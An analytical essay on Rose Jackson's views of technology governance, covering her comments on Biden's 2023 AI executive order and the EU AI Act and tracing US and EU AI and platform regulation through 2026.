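# Rose Jackson on AI governance, democracy and human rights

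## Who Rose Jackson is and what the argument rests on

Rose Jackson is a former US diplomat who directed the Democracy + Tech Initiative at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank focused mainly on ties between North America and Europe. She works on technology governance, which covers the laws, technical standards and international agreements that determine how companies and states may use digital tools. She argues that these rules should protect the same human rights online that people have offline. She also wants governments to write them with civil society, meaning organised groups outside government and business, such as rights organisations and community associations.

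Only a small part of this work is about artificial intelligence. Jackson commented briefly on President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 and on the EU AI Act that December. In June 2024 she spoke about the internet itself at a UN forum in Geneva and on a podcast where she called it the foundation of AI.

### Career and present role

Jackson was chief of staff of the State Department's Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor during the Obama administration, according to the Atlantic Council's profile page *Rose Jackson*. Congress gave the bureau money to support people defending internet freedom abroad, so her office was already promoting the open internet as part of American diplomacy. Jackson also advised political parties, parliaments and civil society organisations in East and Southern Africa for the National Democratic Institute, a US body that supports democratic institutions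 in other countries. It is fair to infer that this work explains why she often asks how disputes between the United States and China look to people who live in neither country.

The Democracy + Tech Initiative belonged to the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), the part of the Atlantic Council that investigates disinformation. The Atlantic Council's *Democracy + Tech Initiative* describes the programme's subject as how technology is "funded, built, and governed" and what that means for democratic societies. Jackson used the same three verbs in June 2024, when she and three colleagues were interviewed for the website Tech Policy Press (Hendrix 2024, *Internet Governance Is At A Crossroads*). Some of what she said there is therefore the programme's position as much as her own.

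The Atlantic Council now lists Jackson as the initiative's former director. Older profiles, including DFRLab's *Rose Jackson* and Tech Policy Press' *Rose Jackson*, still describe her as "currently" in the post. None of them lists a later job, and web and news searches found none.

### Two ways of making rules

Much of what Jackson says depends on who gets to make the rules. In multistakeholder governance, governments, companies, engineers, researchers and civil society all take part. In the Internet Engineering Task Force, for example, participants agree the internet's technical standards from the bottom up, by consensus. In multilateral governance, governments negotiate with one another and either consult everyone else or leave them out. One example is the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation that diplomats were negotiating in New York at the time of the podcast.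 An engineer who thinks a proposed standard will break something can raise the problem directly in the task force, but would need a government to raise it at the UN.

Both examples come from Konstantinos Komaitis, Jackson's colleague at the initiative, who gave most of the history in the conversation with Hendrix.

Iria Puyosa, another Atlantic Council researcher on the podcast, said that governments in Latin America and Africa lean towards UN control, while most civil society organisations in the same regions favour the multistakeholder model. The dispute is therefore poorly described, as it often is, as one between the West and the Global Majority, a term many writers prefer to "Global South" for the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, where most people live.

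### What Jackson has written

DFRLab's author pages list about a dozen pieces by Jackson dated between November 2021 and June 2024. Only two are about AI, the comments on the executive order and the AI Act, and both appear on pages with comments from other experts.

Most of the others concern online platforms and data. In late 2023 she and colleagues wrote two analyses of the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. One examined how the law fared when war broke out between Israel and Hamas, and the other examined what platforms disclosed about the languages their content moderators speak. In February 2024 she followed these with a paper on TikTok, written with Seth Stodder and Kenton Thibaut. That winter she also commented briefly on a US order restricting data transfers and on the bill to force TikTok's sale. In May 2024 she was one of seven people who annotated the State Department's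 new strategy for cyberspace. In an earlier article, from November 2021, she and Daniel Fried discussed President Biden's democracy summit and asked for attention to technology standards and a larger place for civil society.

The earliest text that touches on AI is Jackson's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in December 2021. The hearing was about the algorithms platforms use to hold people's attention, and its agenda, set out in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Disrupting Dangerous Algorithms* (2021), included the transparency of "automated processes and artificial intelligence". According to DFRLab's *Democracy + Tech Initiative Director Rose Jackson Testifies to Senate* (2021), she asked Congress to pass privacy law and warned that the United States was ceding power to other countries, including China, by taking no position. She also called transparency a means and not an end, and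 said it was of little use without a fair process and someone to hold to account.

She also warned against treating algorithms as infallible, because people might then defer to them on whether someone gets a loan or what sentence a court imposes. Her later argument about the internet does not replace this warning, which is about automated decisions themselves.

#### The Freedom Online Coalition paper

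Jackson's longest piece is DFRLab's *An introduction to the Freedom Online Coalition* (2022), which she wrote with Leah Fiddler and Jacqueline Malaret. The coalition is a group of governments, founded in 2011, that have pledged to protect human rights online. The paper gives the number of members as thirty-four in one place and thirty-five in another. The three authors read the coalition's public records, interviewed civil society leaders who had worked with it, and consulted former officials.

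They open by contrasting two models: an open internet governed by a multistakeholder community, and an authoritarian one in which states use technology against privacy, free expression and assembly. They then criticise the democracies, calling their coalition a "conceptually important body with disappointing impact". It had no dedicated funding, and its support office ran on about $625,000 in 2022. It had criticised a country by name in a joint statement only once, over a Vietnamese internet law in 2013. Few of its members came from the Global Majority.

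The coalition's credibility suffered most when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013 that exposed mass digital surveillance by the United States, a founding member. One of the coalition's working groups brought officials and activists together to discuss surveillance and produced recommendations. Governments did little with the recommendations, and some of the activists gave up on the coalition.

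That episode matters for anyone who wants civil society to take part, because it did take part and made little difference. The coalition is also hard to classify. The paper calls it multilateral because only governments are members, yet it has a standing network of outside advisers and mixed task forces. One of those task forces, set up in 2020, deals with AI and human rights. The paper mentions it and a joint statement on AI, but doesn't report what either achieved.

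#### *Scaling Trust on the Web*

*Scaling Trust on the Web* (2023), a much larger report from the Atlantic Council, has a good deal to say about AI. It is the work of a task force of about forty people from companies, universities, foundations and civil society, with Kat Duffy as director. Jackson's initiative housed the task force, and she was a member. She also sat on its steering committee, which helped to set the scope and reviewed drafts before the wider membership saw them. Duffy thanks her for support and guidance. But the named author is DFRLab, and according to the text, the analysis does not represent the individual opinion of any member. The report is therefore good evidence of what the initiative was willing to publish, but weak evidence of what Jackson thinks on any given point.

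The report is about "trust and safety", the work of protecting people from harm on online services. It treats generative AI, software that produces text or images on request, as one of three developments that would change that work, alongside decentralised social networks and virtual reality. On AI, it mostly lists research questions for funders to support, such as whether generative AI could improve moderation in languages other than the dominant ones or spare human moderators the worst material, and whether watermarks on machine-made content would help people judge what they see. Its one firm claim on AI is that human moderators will remain necessary however good the automated tools become.

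Two of its other points resemble views Jackson has expressed under her own name. Task force members feared that EU platform rules would draw companies' attention away from vulnerable communities, particularly those that do not use English. The recommendations also state that when a law requires companies or regulators to consult civil society, someone has to pay for the time this takes. The two documents support each other on this second point, since the coalition paper describes working groups that faltered partly because they lacked resources.

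The report also uses the term "Global Majority" to include marginalised people within rich countries, a wider sense than the geographical one used here.

### The argument from the open internet

Jackson's case for caring about internet governance came in one long answer on the podcast, after Hendrix asked what worried her about the UN negotiations. She did not number her points, but they separate into steps:

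1. The internet is interconnected by design, so decisions about governing it affect everyone who uses it.
2. AI and other new technologies rest on it.
3. People now rely on it to speak, to organise and to share information, so their basic rights depend on it as well.
4. An internet that states control entirely would therefore undermine those rights, whatever anyone builds on top.

Jackson supports her claim about interconnection by saying that the internet's designers meant it to be a network on which no country could declare its own rules and shut out information from abroad. Komaitis had already described the engineering behind this, a decentralised system with no centre of control. But in the same conversation Kenton Thibaut, the Atlantic Council's China specialist, described Beijing's long effort to build a domestic internet whose content and hardware the government controls. If a state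 can filter its own network while the rest of the world carries on, the effects of some governance decisions stay largely within its borders. Jackson's claim is most convincing for the parts of the internet that everyone shares, such as the domain name system, which matches web addresses to machines, because a bad decision there could affect every user.

Jackson assumes that AI rests on the internet. She gives this premise half a sentence, in which AI stands for new technology in general. It is partly true as an engineering claim, because developers gather much of their training data from the web and most people reach AI systems through it. But neither fact requires the internet to be *open*. A company can train a model on data it has already copied and offer it to customers inside a heavily filtered national network. The premise is stronger as a political claim. If a government can see and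 block whatever its citizens send, an AI service that runs over the same network gives them no protection from that government, however well its makers behave. Jackson's conclusion needs only this weaker version of the premise, which she does not spell out.

Jackson supports her claim that rights depend on the internet with examples more than proof. She cites activists pushing for freedom, artists working together across borders, and the general observation that nearly every part of modern life now runs through digital tools. The coalition paper describes how protesters organised online in Iran in 2009 and across the Arab world in 2011, and how governments answered with censorship, surveillance and shutdowns. This is decent evidence that the internet matters to free expression and association, but also that interconnection helps the police. Jackson herself calls the internet's reach a double-edged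 sword.

The last step is the weakest. Total state control would threaten the rights Jackson lists, but few of the governments in the UN talks were asking for that. Thibaut said that many countries drawn to China's language of "cyber sovereignty" want to connect their populations and deliver public services, though she worried that the language brings controls with it. Jackson grants part of this. She said that if you ask most governments in the G77, the developing countries' negotiating bloc at the UN, whether they should have more say over the internet, "of course the answer is, yes". She said she would have liked to discuss reform but thought that defending the foundations had to come first.

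So the argument also depends on the premise that a bigger role for governments now would lead to nearly full control later. Thibaut's account of China's strategy gives some reason to believe this. Jackson does not argue for it separately, and a reader who doubts it could accept everything else she says and still support a modest increase in the UN's role.

The second limit, which matters more for AI, is that an open internet may be necessary for these rights but is not enough to secure them. Even where the internet is open, a lender can use a scoring system that wrongly refuses people loans. Jackson's Senate testimony dealt with that kind of harm, and the podcast argument adds nothing to it. The argument gives reasons to defend an open internet but very little guidance on how to regulate an AI model.

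Later in the conversation she turned to the United States, where she had more evidence. She called US technology policy at home and abroad "incoherent". American officials told other countries not to buy Chinese technology, she said, while American companies collected people's data with as little protection or recourse as Chinese ones. She asked why someone in the middle of Senegal would care about the difference. She argued that the United States negotiates badly because it has no settled view of how to govern its own technology companies. She had asked Congress for privacy law in 2021, and the coalition paper a year later reported the complaint that democracies condemn abroad what they sometimes do at home. Jackson did not mention AI at this point, but if she is right, American rules for AI at home also affect what American diplomats can credibly ask of other countries.

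## The US executive order on AI of October 2023

President Biden signed an executive order on artificial intelligence on October 30, 2023. An executive order is a president's binding instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it. Congress had passed no general law on AI or privacy, so Biden could use only the powers and money that agencies already had. Jackson welcomed how he used them.

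### What Biden ordered

The strictest duties fell on companies building the largest models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security, for instance by helping amateurs make biological weapons. Developers had to disclose what they were training or planned to train, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the duty covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

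The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidelines for the tests. Maia Hamin, a cybersecurity researcher at the Atlantic Council, called the combination of standards and compulsory disclosure a "one-two punch" that might lead to pre-release testing without a new law.

At the signing, Biden said companies would have to prove their most powerful systems safe "before allowing them to be used" (Biden administration, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, 2023). But the order's reporting section gives the government no power to block a model. A company that ran the tests, got alarming results and reported them would have met its duty.

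Most of the order dealt with the rest of the government. Biden told the Labor Department to write principles for employers who use AI, the Department of Housing and Urban Development to explain how discrimination law applies to software that screens tenants, and the Education Department to produce guidance for schools. Each agency also had to appoint a chief AI officer.

### Jackson's reading

Jackson's three-paragraph comment is one of eleven in Brookie, Whitman and colleagues, *What does Biden's new executive order mean for the future of AI?* She began with the earlier steps that the order built on. In 2022 the White House had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding statement of what people should be able to expect from automated systems. NIST had written a framework to help organisations manage the risks of AI, and the administration had negotiated voluntary pledges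 with the major AI companies. Jackson pointed out that these steps had already served as the basis for American diplomacy on the AI code of conduct that the G7 group of rich democracies released the same morning as the order. In 2021 she had warned the Senate that the United States was losing influence by taking no position on technology, so she was probably glad to see it take one.

She then argued that the order was "more than just posturing", because it required every agency to examine where AI mattered in its own field. She called this a major step towards a sectoral approach, in which existing agencies regulate AI in the fields they already oversee, such as health or finance, rather than leaving it to one AI law or regulator. She also saw "plenty of hooks for meaningful action" in the order's data privacy provisions and its call for legislation. Biden had made the same call at the signing,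 saying that "we need Congress to act".

Jackson ends her comment by saying that the order would prepare the country to have "hard conversations", but she does not say what they are about. She also does not mention civil society, though she regularly raised its role in rule-making and parts of the order were relevant to it. Biden told agencies to take the views of civil society into account "as feasible", along with those of industry, academics and unions. For a new board on AI safety and security, he called for experts from companies, universities and government, but not from civil society.

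### One agency at work

The health department shows what Jackson had in mind. Suppose a hospital uses software to predict which patients are about to deteriorate, and the software misses the signs more often in one group of patients than in another. The Federal Register text gave the department several tasks that bear on such a case:

- A task force had to write a plan for AI in health care, covering human oversight of what the software recommends and checks on how it performs across different groups of patients.
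- The department had to work out how to assess such tools before they reach the market and how to monitor them afterwards.
- It had to consider how to help hospitals that receive federal money understand and obey the laws against discrimination.
- With outside patient-safety organisations, it had to set up a programme to track clinical errors caused by AI and circulate advice on avoiding them.

A failure at one hospital could therefore become a warning to others, and the department could respond to a complaint under existing discrimination law. A general AI regulator would probably do this less well, since the work depends on knowing what a clinical error looks like and on relationships with hospitals. This is the best argument for the sectoral approach, though Jackson doesn't state it in her short comment.

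However, the tasks would mostly produce plans and advice. The task force's plan would "possibly" include regulation, and the safety programme would issue informal guidelines. The timetable was also slow. The department had ninety days to create the task force, which then had a year to write its plan. A plan that met both deadlines could still arrive in late January 2025, about a week after the next president took office, and turning it into rules would be up to the new administration.

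The order also reached fewer agencies than Jackson's phrase "every government agency" implies. Its definition of an agency excludes the independent regulators, including several of the main financial ones, so Biden could only encourage them to act. The order addressed both examples Jackson had given the Senate in 2021, automated decisions on loans and on criminal sentences, but neither provision would by itself have changed the outcome for a borrower or a defendant. Biden encouraged the consumer finance and housing finance regulators to consider making lenders check their models for bias. He required the attorney general to report on the use of AI in sentencing and recommend best practices.

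Two other contributors to Brookie and colleagues doubted that the agencies could do all the work assigned to them. Rachel Gillum, who also worked at the software company Salesforce, warned that enforcement would be inconsistent unless agencies had enough expertise and coordinated with one another. Carole House pointed to gaps in the government's authority over critical infrastructure and to the number of tasks that might not be funded. Jackson acknowledged that the administration was working "within the powers it has", but did not discuss whether those powers were enough.

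### Rights or risks

The sharpest disagreement with Jackson came from Steven Tiell, a fellow at the council's GeoTech Center. He called the order "vaporware", the software industry's word for a product that is announced but never delivered. He also thought it had abandoned the Blueprint's philosophy by moving from a rights-based approach to a mixed one that was mainly risk-based. A rights-based approach starts from what people are owed when a machine helps decide something about them, such as notice, an explanation and a human being to appeal to, while a risk-based approach puts the heaviest duties on the systems that could do the most harm. As evidence, Tiell listed eight terms that he said the order never mentioned, including notice, recourse, transparency and explainability.

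This is wrong about the order's text. Biden told the White House budget office to set minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety, and the order states that these derive partly from the Blueprint. They include "providing notice of the use of AI" and offering human consideration and remedies to people harmed by a decision. The health department's plan for automated systems in public benefits was to cover notice to recipients and appeals to human reviewers. The order also encourages independent regulators to clarify their expectations for transparency and for companies' ability to explain their models.

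Tiell's broader complaint has more merit. The firmest of these protections apply to the government's own AI and to public benefits. Someone rejected by a private employer's hiring software gained no new right to an explanation. Under the order, notice and appeal are "risk-management practices" that agencies apply where appropriate, and its standard closing clause means it creates no right anyone can enforce in court. The order kept parts of the Blueprint only as procedures for officials, which provide much less than a bill of rights would.

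Jackson's comment does not address any of this. She named the Blueprint as one of the order's foundations, which the order's text supports, but she didn't ask how much of the Blueprint's content the order kept. Given her background in human rights policy, this is the most surprising gap in the comment, though the format may explain it.

Lloyd Whitman, who directed the GeoTech Center, wrote that much of the order's force would depend on rules and other administrative steps that take time, face review in court and "can be revoked by a future administration". He wanted Congress to legislate because he thought only legislation could make the order last. Jackson also wanted legislation, but in her account the order made it easier to achieve.

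Jackson sounded less hopeful by June 2024, when the order was still in force. She complained on the podcast that American technology policy was incoherent. Her complaint was not about the order, but it suggests that she did not think the order had solved the problem.

### Revocation and the AI Action Plan

Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the US Code notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. In another order that month (Federal Register, 2025), he told his advisers to review all policies, regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under Biden's order.

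Whitman had been right about the danger, but the need for a review shows that revocation did not automatically undo what agencies had finished or repeal the laws they enforce. A landlord whose screening software discriminates is still subject to the Fair Housing Act, whoever is president. The sectoral approach is more durable than the order in this respect because its legal force comes from Congress. Agencies do lose the instruction to look for AI in their fields and the deadline for doing so.

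In July 2025 the new administration published its AI Action Plan. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the plan as a call to find and remove "onerous regulations" that hold back American AI. Graham Brookie, Trey Herr and colleagues assessed the plan for the Atlantic Council, without Jackson. Brookie, who had also commented on Biden's order, found more continuity than the rhetoric suggested, particularly on infrastructure, chip-making and talent. Herr noted that NIST again had many of the tasks. Brookie saw the main break in "governance and guardrails", the part of Biden's policy that Jackson had praised.

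The plan also reversed some of the diplomacy Jackson had described. Trisha Ray thought it undermined consensus-based work on AI in international bodies, and noticed an apparent jibe at the same G7 code of conduct. Mark Scott, from Jackson's initiative, wrote that Washington had pulled back from formerly bipartisan causes such as an open and interoperable internet. Jackson later made a similar argument, but Scott's judgement is not evidence of hers.

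### Oversight returns in another form

By the middle of 2026 the Trump administration had become more interested in the most powerful models. Trump's order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told officials to design a scheme under which developers could give the government access to such models for up to thirty days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, would decide which models counted, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treated this as a sharp change of course. Trump's order was narrower than Biden's because it concerned cybersecurity, and softer because developers could decline. It also ruled out using the scheme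 to create compulsory licences.

In practice, policy seems to have become stricter than that text. In July, the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warned that, until Congress acts, American developers' flagship products "can be suspended with little warning". Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president nevertheless spoke in September of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Days later, the Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argued that the industry accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

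*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October the White House introduced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force has since given developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. So the executive branch is again overseeing AI, but with intelligence and security officials in the lead. Jackson had hoped the work would be spread more widely across government, with health or labour officials, for example, each working out what AI meant for the people they serve.

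Congress has been slower. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026) compares three bills on the most advanced models that were under discussion in early December. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest by requiring approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues regard as close to what the administration already does. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft.

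If Jackson's "hard conversations" meant a serious debate in Congress, that debate is now happening, three years later, but its subject has changed. Biden's order had two parts, one on the most powerful models and one on how AI is used in each field. The bills strengthen the first part considerably by replacing a duty to report with a power to refuse. They also continue the turn towards risk that Tiell regretted. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described the original FRONTIER Act as a "risk-based system" with duties that depend on a developer's size.

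A Commerce regulator could work alongside the existing agencies. But a regulator that looks for catastrophic risks in the largest models is unlikely to notice a small program that misjudges patients in one hospital or borrowers at one bank. The country still relies on existing laws for those cases, and on each agency's willingness to apply them to AI.

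## The EU AI Act agreement of December 2023

On December 8, 2023, less than six weeks after Biden signed his order, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed on a general law on artificial intelligence. The talks took thirty-six hours over three days.

The AI Act sets duties according to how much harm a system could do. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour and treats them accordingly. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for managing workers and tools for policing, border control and critical infrastructure. Their developers must document how they trained the system and explain it to users, and people must have a way to seek redress. The only duty for limited-risk systems is openness, so users must be told that a chatbot is a machine. The Act adds no duties for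 most other software, such as spam filters. Separate rules cover general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT.

The Act's final text puts credit scoring and tools that assist judges in the high-risk tier. These uses are close to the two examples Jackson gave the Senate in 2021. At least on paper, the Act addresses them more directly than Biden's order did.

### Jackson's comment

Jackson was one of seven Atlantic Council experts who responded to the agreement within days, in Burwell, Brookie and colleagues' *Experts react*. Nobody outside the negotiations had seen a text, and she first advised readers to treat "definitive takes with a bit of skepticism". She said the negotiators had fought over exemptions for national security and police, the treatment of large generative models, and bans on practices such as monitoring workers' emotions. She added that the law would not come into force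 for another two years.

She said she would watch two other EU laws more closely, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest technology companies from shutting out competitors. Their rules on transparency and access to data would "set a global standard" for what companies disclose, she wrote, and would affect the AI Act or even apply directly to parts of it. She added that the United States still had to pass a comprehensive privacy law "to even have a shot at meaningfully engaging".

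### The final text and its delays

Jackson's caution was sensible. She called the Act "recently passed", but Parliament and the member states still had to vote on it, which they did in the spring of 2024.

Her two-year estimate was less accurate. The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its duties started to apply later, in stages. Its bans applied from February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026.

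The European Union postponed the rules for high-risk systems in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect on July 27, six days before the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Free-standing high-risk systems now have until December 2, 2027, and those built into products such as medical devices have until August 2, 2028. The Council of member states gives the same dates in *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

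The regulation's preamble gives two main reasons: the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late, and so were the national authorities and assessors meant to check it. Nicole Lawler, another contributor to Burwell and colleagues, had warned in 2023 that a shortage of staff and money, or weak commitment from member states, could leave the Act without effective enforcement. The preamble now calls for the Commission, the EU's executive, to give its AI Office enough permanent expert staff to enforce the law in reasonable time.

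According to the same preamble, the changes do not reduce the protection of fundamental rights, but that is hard to accept for the period of the delay. A person whose bank uses a faulty scoring system will not have the protection of the Act's high-risk duties until four years after the political deal. Legislators did add protection in one area by banning, from December 2026, AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

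### Exemptions for police and national security

Jackson did not say whether the negotiators had struck the right balance on police powers. The rights critique in Burwell and colleagues comes from her colleague Komaitis, who argued that the deal's carveouts invited abuse and could allow mass surveillance. The deal banned emotion recognition at work and in schools, for instance, but police could still use it. The ban on using biometric data to sort people into categories also had exceptions for police, and member states could claim a further exemption for national security. During the final talks, seventy civil society groups and thirty-four individual experts had urged the EU institutions not to trade away citizens' rights.

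Kenneth Propp, a former legal counsellor at the US mission to the EU, was more sympathetic. He described the rules on live facial recognition as a classic compromise between a Parliament that feared constant surveillance and governments that wanted the technology for events such as the Paris Olympics. Police could use it only for listed purposes, such as finding victims of certain crimes or preventing a terrorist attack. The final text also normally requires a court or independent authority to approve each use in advance, which addresses part of Komaitis's objection.

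The Act excludes systems used solely for national security, so it does not limit surveillance that a government classifies as national security. It treats police use of emotion recognition as high-risk rather than banning it, and the main high-risk duties will not apply until December 2027. The 2026 changes also leave national authorities to supervise police and border systems built on general-purpose models, as EEAS notes, where the AI Office might otherwise have done so. A country that wants to make broad use of its exemptions will therefore be supervised first by its own officials.

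Frances Burwell, a fellow at the council's Europe Center, saw the Act as drawing a line between those who protect citizens from AI's abuses and those who use AI to strengthen the state. The exemptions make that line much less clear.

### What the first platform disclosures contained

Jackson had reason to recommend the DSA as a guide. Two days before the AI deal, she, Komaitis and Jacqueline Malaret had published DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023). The DSA puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines that reach about 45 million people a month in the EU, a tenth of its population, including a duty to report how many people moderate content in each of the EU's twenty-four official languages. A platform with no Danish-speaking moderator, for example, may miss an obvious threat in Danish.

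The three authors compared the first reports from six companies. Google, Meta and TikTok covered all twenty-four languages. Snapchat listed twelve under the heading "language support" and did not mention moderation. X and LinkedIn reported on eleven each, and neither had any moderators for Danish. X said that all of its 2,294 moderators worldwide spoke English. TikTok had only one or two people for Maltese and for Irish. Meta had more users in Italy than in Germany but a disproportionate number of German-speaking moderators, even allowing for Austria.

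These crude figures do not show how well the moderators work or how much material each one handles, and Google warned against adding its language totals together because some staff appeared more than once. Miller (2023), in *First Transparency Reports Under Digital Services Act Are Difficult to Compare*, found the same problem across the reports. But before the law, outsiders had to rely on whatever companies chose to publish, and a later analysis in Tech Policy Press found the DSA reports deeper and better organised than earlier ones. The three authors presented the numbers as a means to accountability that would help governments and civil society ask better questions. Jackson had told the Senate much the same in 2021.

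### How researchers get data, and why it bears on AI

Published reports contain only totals. To find out what a platform's systems actually do, the DSA gives researchers a way to request internal data:

1. The researcher first checks whether public data would be enough, as Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains. Coimisiún na Meán is Ireland's media regulator. Requests for public data go straight to the platform.
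2. If public data won't do, the researcher applies to a national regulator for "vetted" status. Guidance from the European Commission (2025) requires a link to a research institution, a project on systemic risks or on a platform's efforts to reduce them, and a promise to publish the results free of charge.
3. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides. If it approves, it sends the platform a request for the data, and the platform can ask for changes if, say, disclosure would expose trade secrets.
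4. The platform then shares the data, following rules on formats and documentation that the European Commission published in July 2025.

If researchers suspect that a video app steers unhappy teenagers towards material about self-harm, they can use public data to confirm that the videos exist, and could use internal data to see which accounts the app's recommender system showed them to and how often. A recommender of this kind is itself an AI system, so the DSA was already a law about AI in the sense Jackson meant. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns this sort of "rabbit hole".

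Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reported that in August 2026 the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA. ChatGPT was the first chatbot to come under the strictest rules and was given four months to comply. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, writes that services in that class must assess their risks, pay for independent audits and give researchers data. The label is awkward because the law has no category for very large AI platforms, a gap the social scientist Katrin Weller pointed out in a lecture summarised by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

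The 2026 regulation then linked the two laws. If an AI system is part of a very large platform or search engine, or counts as one itself, the DSA's risk assessments and audits become the "first point of entry" for examining it under the AI Act. This is close to what Jackson predicted, and is the best evidence that she was right to look at the DSA. However, officials who obtain information under one law can use it to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

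The Digital Markets Act has had a smaller effect on AI so far. It also works differently from Jackson's brief description, because it opens data mainly to competitors and business users. Search Engine Journal reported that a July 2026 decision allows chatbots with search functions to qualify for Google's search data if they meet the act's definition of a search engine.

All of this concerns AI on large online services. The DSA provides no access to a bank's scoring system or a hospital's diagnostic software, however much harm they do. For those systems, people in Europe still depend on the AI Act's postponed duties.

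### Slow access, growing fines

Researchers' access to internal data has come much more slowly than Jackson's emphasis on it implied. The rules took effect only on October 29, 2025, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025). By May 19, 2026, national regulators had received 49 applications, the European Commission reported. A day later, two and a half years after Jackson's comment, Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) quoted a Commission official as saying that no researcher had yet obtained access.

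Enforcement has gone better. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025. One of its three findings was that X had hindered researchers seeking public data, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. Jackson and her co-authors had wondered in 2023 what the Commission would do about X, which they thought had sidestepped the language reporting. The fine was for other breaches, but it showed that a company could be penalized for withholding information. In 2026 the Commission imposed larger fines on the shopping sites Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million), according to Jahangir's (2026) *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*.

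Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that companies' annual risk reports now discuss generative AI throughout, whereas most had treated it as an emerging threat a year earlier. Google added the risk that people form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. TikTok said it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, though it was unclear what share of AI-generated videos this covered. X, which was under investigation over sexual images made with its Grok chatbot, discussed fake intimate images mostly as something people make elsewhere.

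X's report illustrates the weakness of letting companies assess themselves, but regulators can use such reports as evidence against the companies. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission noted that the risk from scam advertisements had barely changed across Meta's first four annual reports, and faulted Meta for not properly assessing those that use AI to impersonate public figures. Meta can still contest the finding.

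Evidence of a "global standard" is weaker. Anyone can read the EU reports, and according to Jackson's study, X's and Snapchat's figures for Hebrew and Arabic were useful well beyond Europe during a war. Buza and Taha (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, list an Australian bill on platforms' "duty of care", introduced in October 2026. The bill suggests a common interest in holding platforms responsible for harm, but not that Australia copied the EU's rules on data. South Korea's AI law, in effect since January 2026, is closer to the AI Act because it puts extra duties on "high-impact" systems, but such a resemblance is still far from a standard that the world has adopted.

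### Fines, an order and the missing privacy law

When Biden signed his order, Burwell identified in Brookie and colleagues its main difference from the AI Act: the Act was legislation with significant fines, while the order depended on the federal government's influence in the market. The final Act allows fines of up to 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover for banned practices and 3 percent for most other breaches. It also binds private companies directly, including foreign ones that sell in Europe, whereas most of Biden's instructions went to federal agencies.

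The Act has also proved harder to undo than the order. Trump revoked the order with a signature, but the EU took more than seven months just to postpone part of the Act, from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to the Council's approval in June 2026. Still, fines don't deter anyone until the duties they enforce apply, so Burwell's contrast is still largely unrealized for high-risk systems.

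The EU has narrowed the Act's scope, moving slightly towards the sectoral approach that Jackson praised in Biden's order. The 2026 regulation removes machinery from the Act's direct scope and has the Commission write AI requirements under the existing machinery law instead. It also allows the Commission to limit the Act's duties where rules for products such as toys or medical devices already give equal protection.

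Jackson also said that the United States needed a privacy law first. She did not explain why, but European law suggests a possible reason. EU data protection law already restricts what companies may do with sensitive information such as a person's health or ethnic origin, so the 2026 regulation could make a narrow exception that lets developers use such data, under strict safeguards, to find and correct bias in their systems. American legislators have no such general rule to which they could add an exception.

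Maia Hamin wrote in Brookie and colleagues (2023) that privacy legislation had been stalled in Congress for years. In 2024, the Republican chair of a House committee and the Democratic chair of a Senate committee backed a draft American Privacy Rights Act, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress without a floor vote in either chamber.

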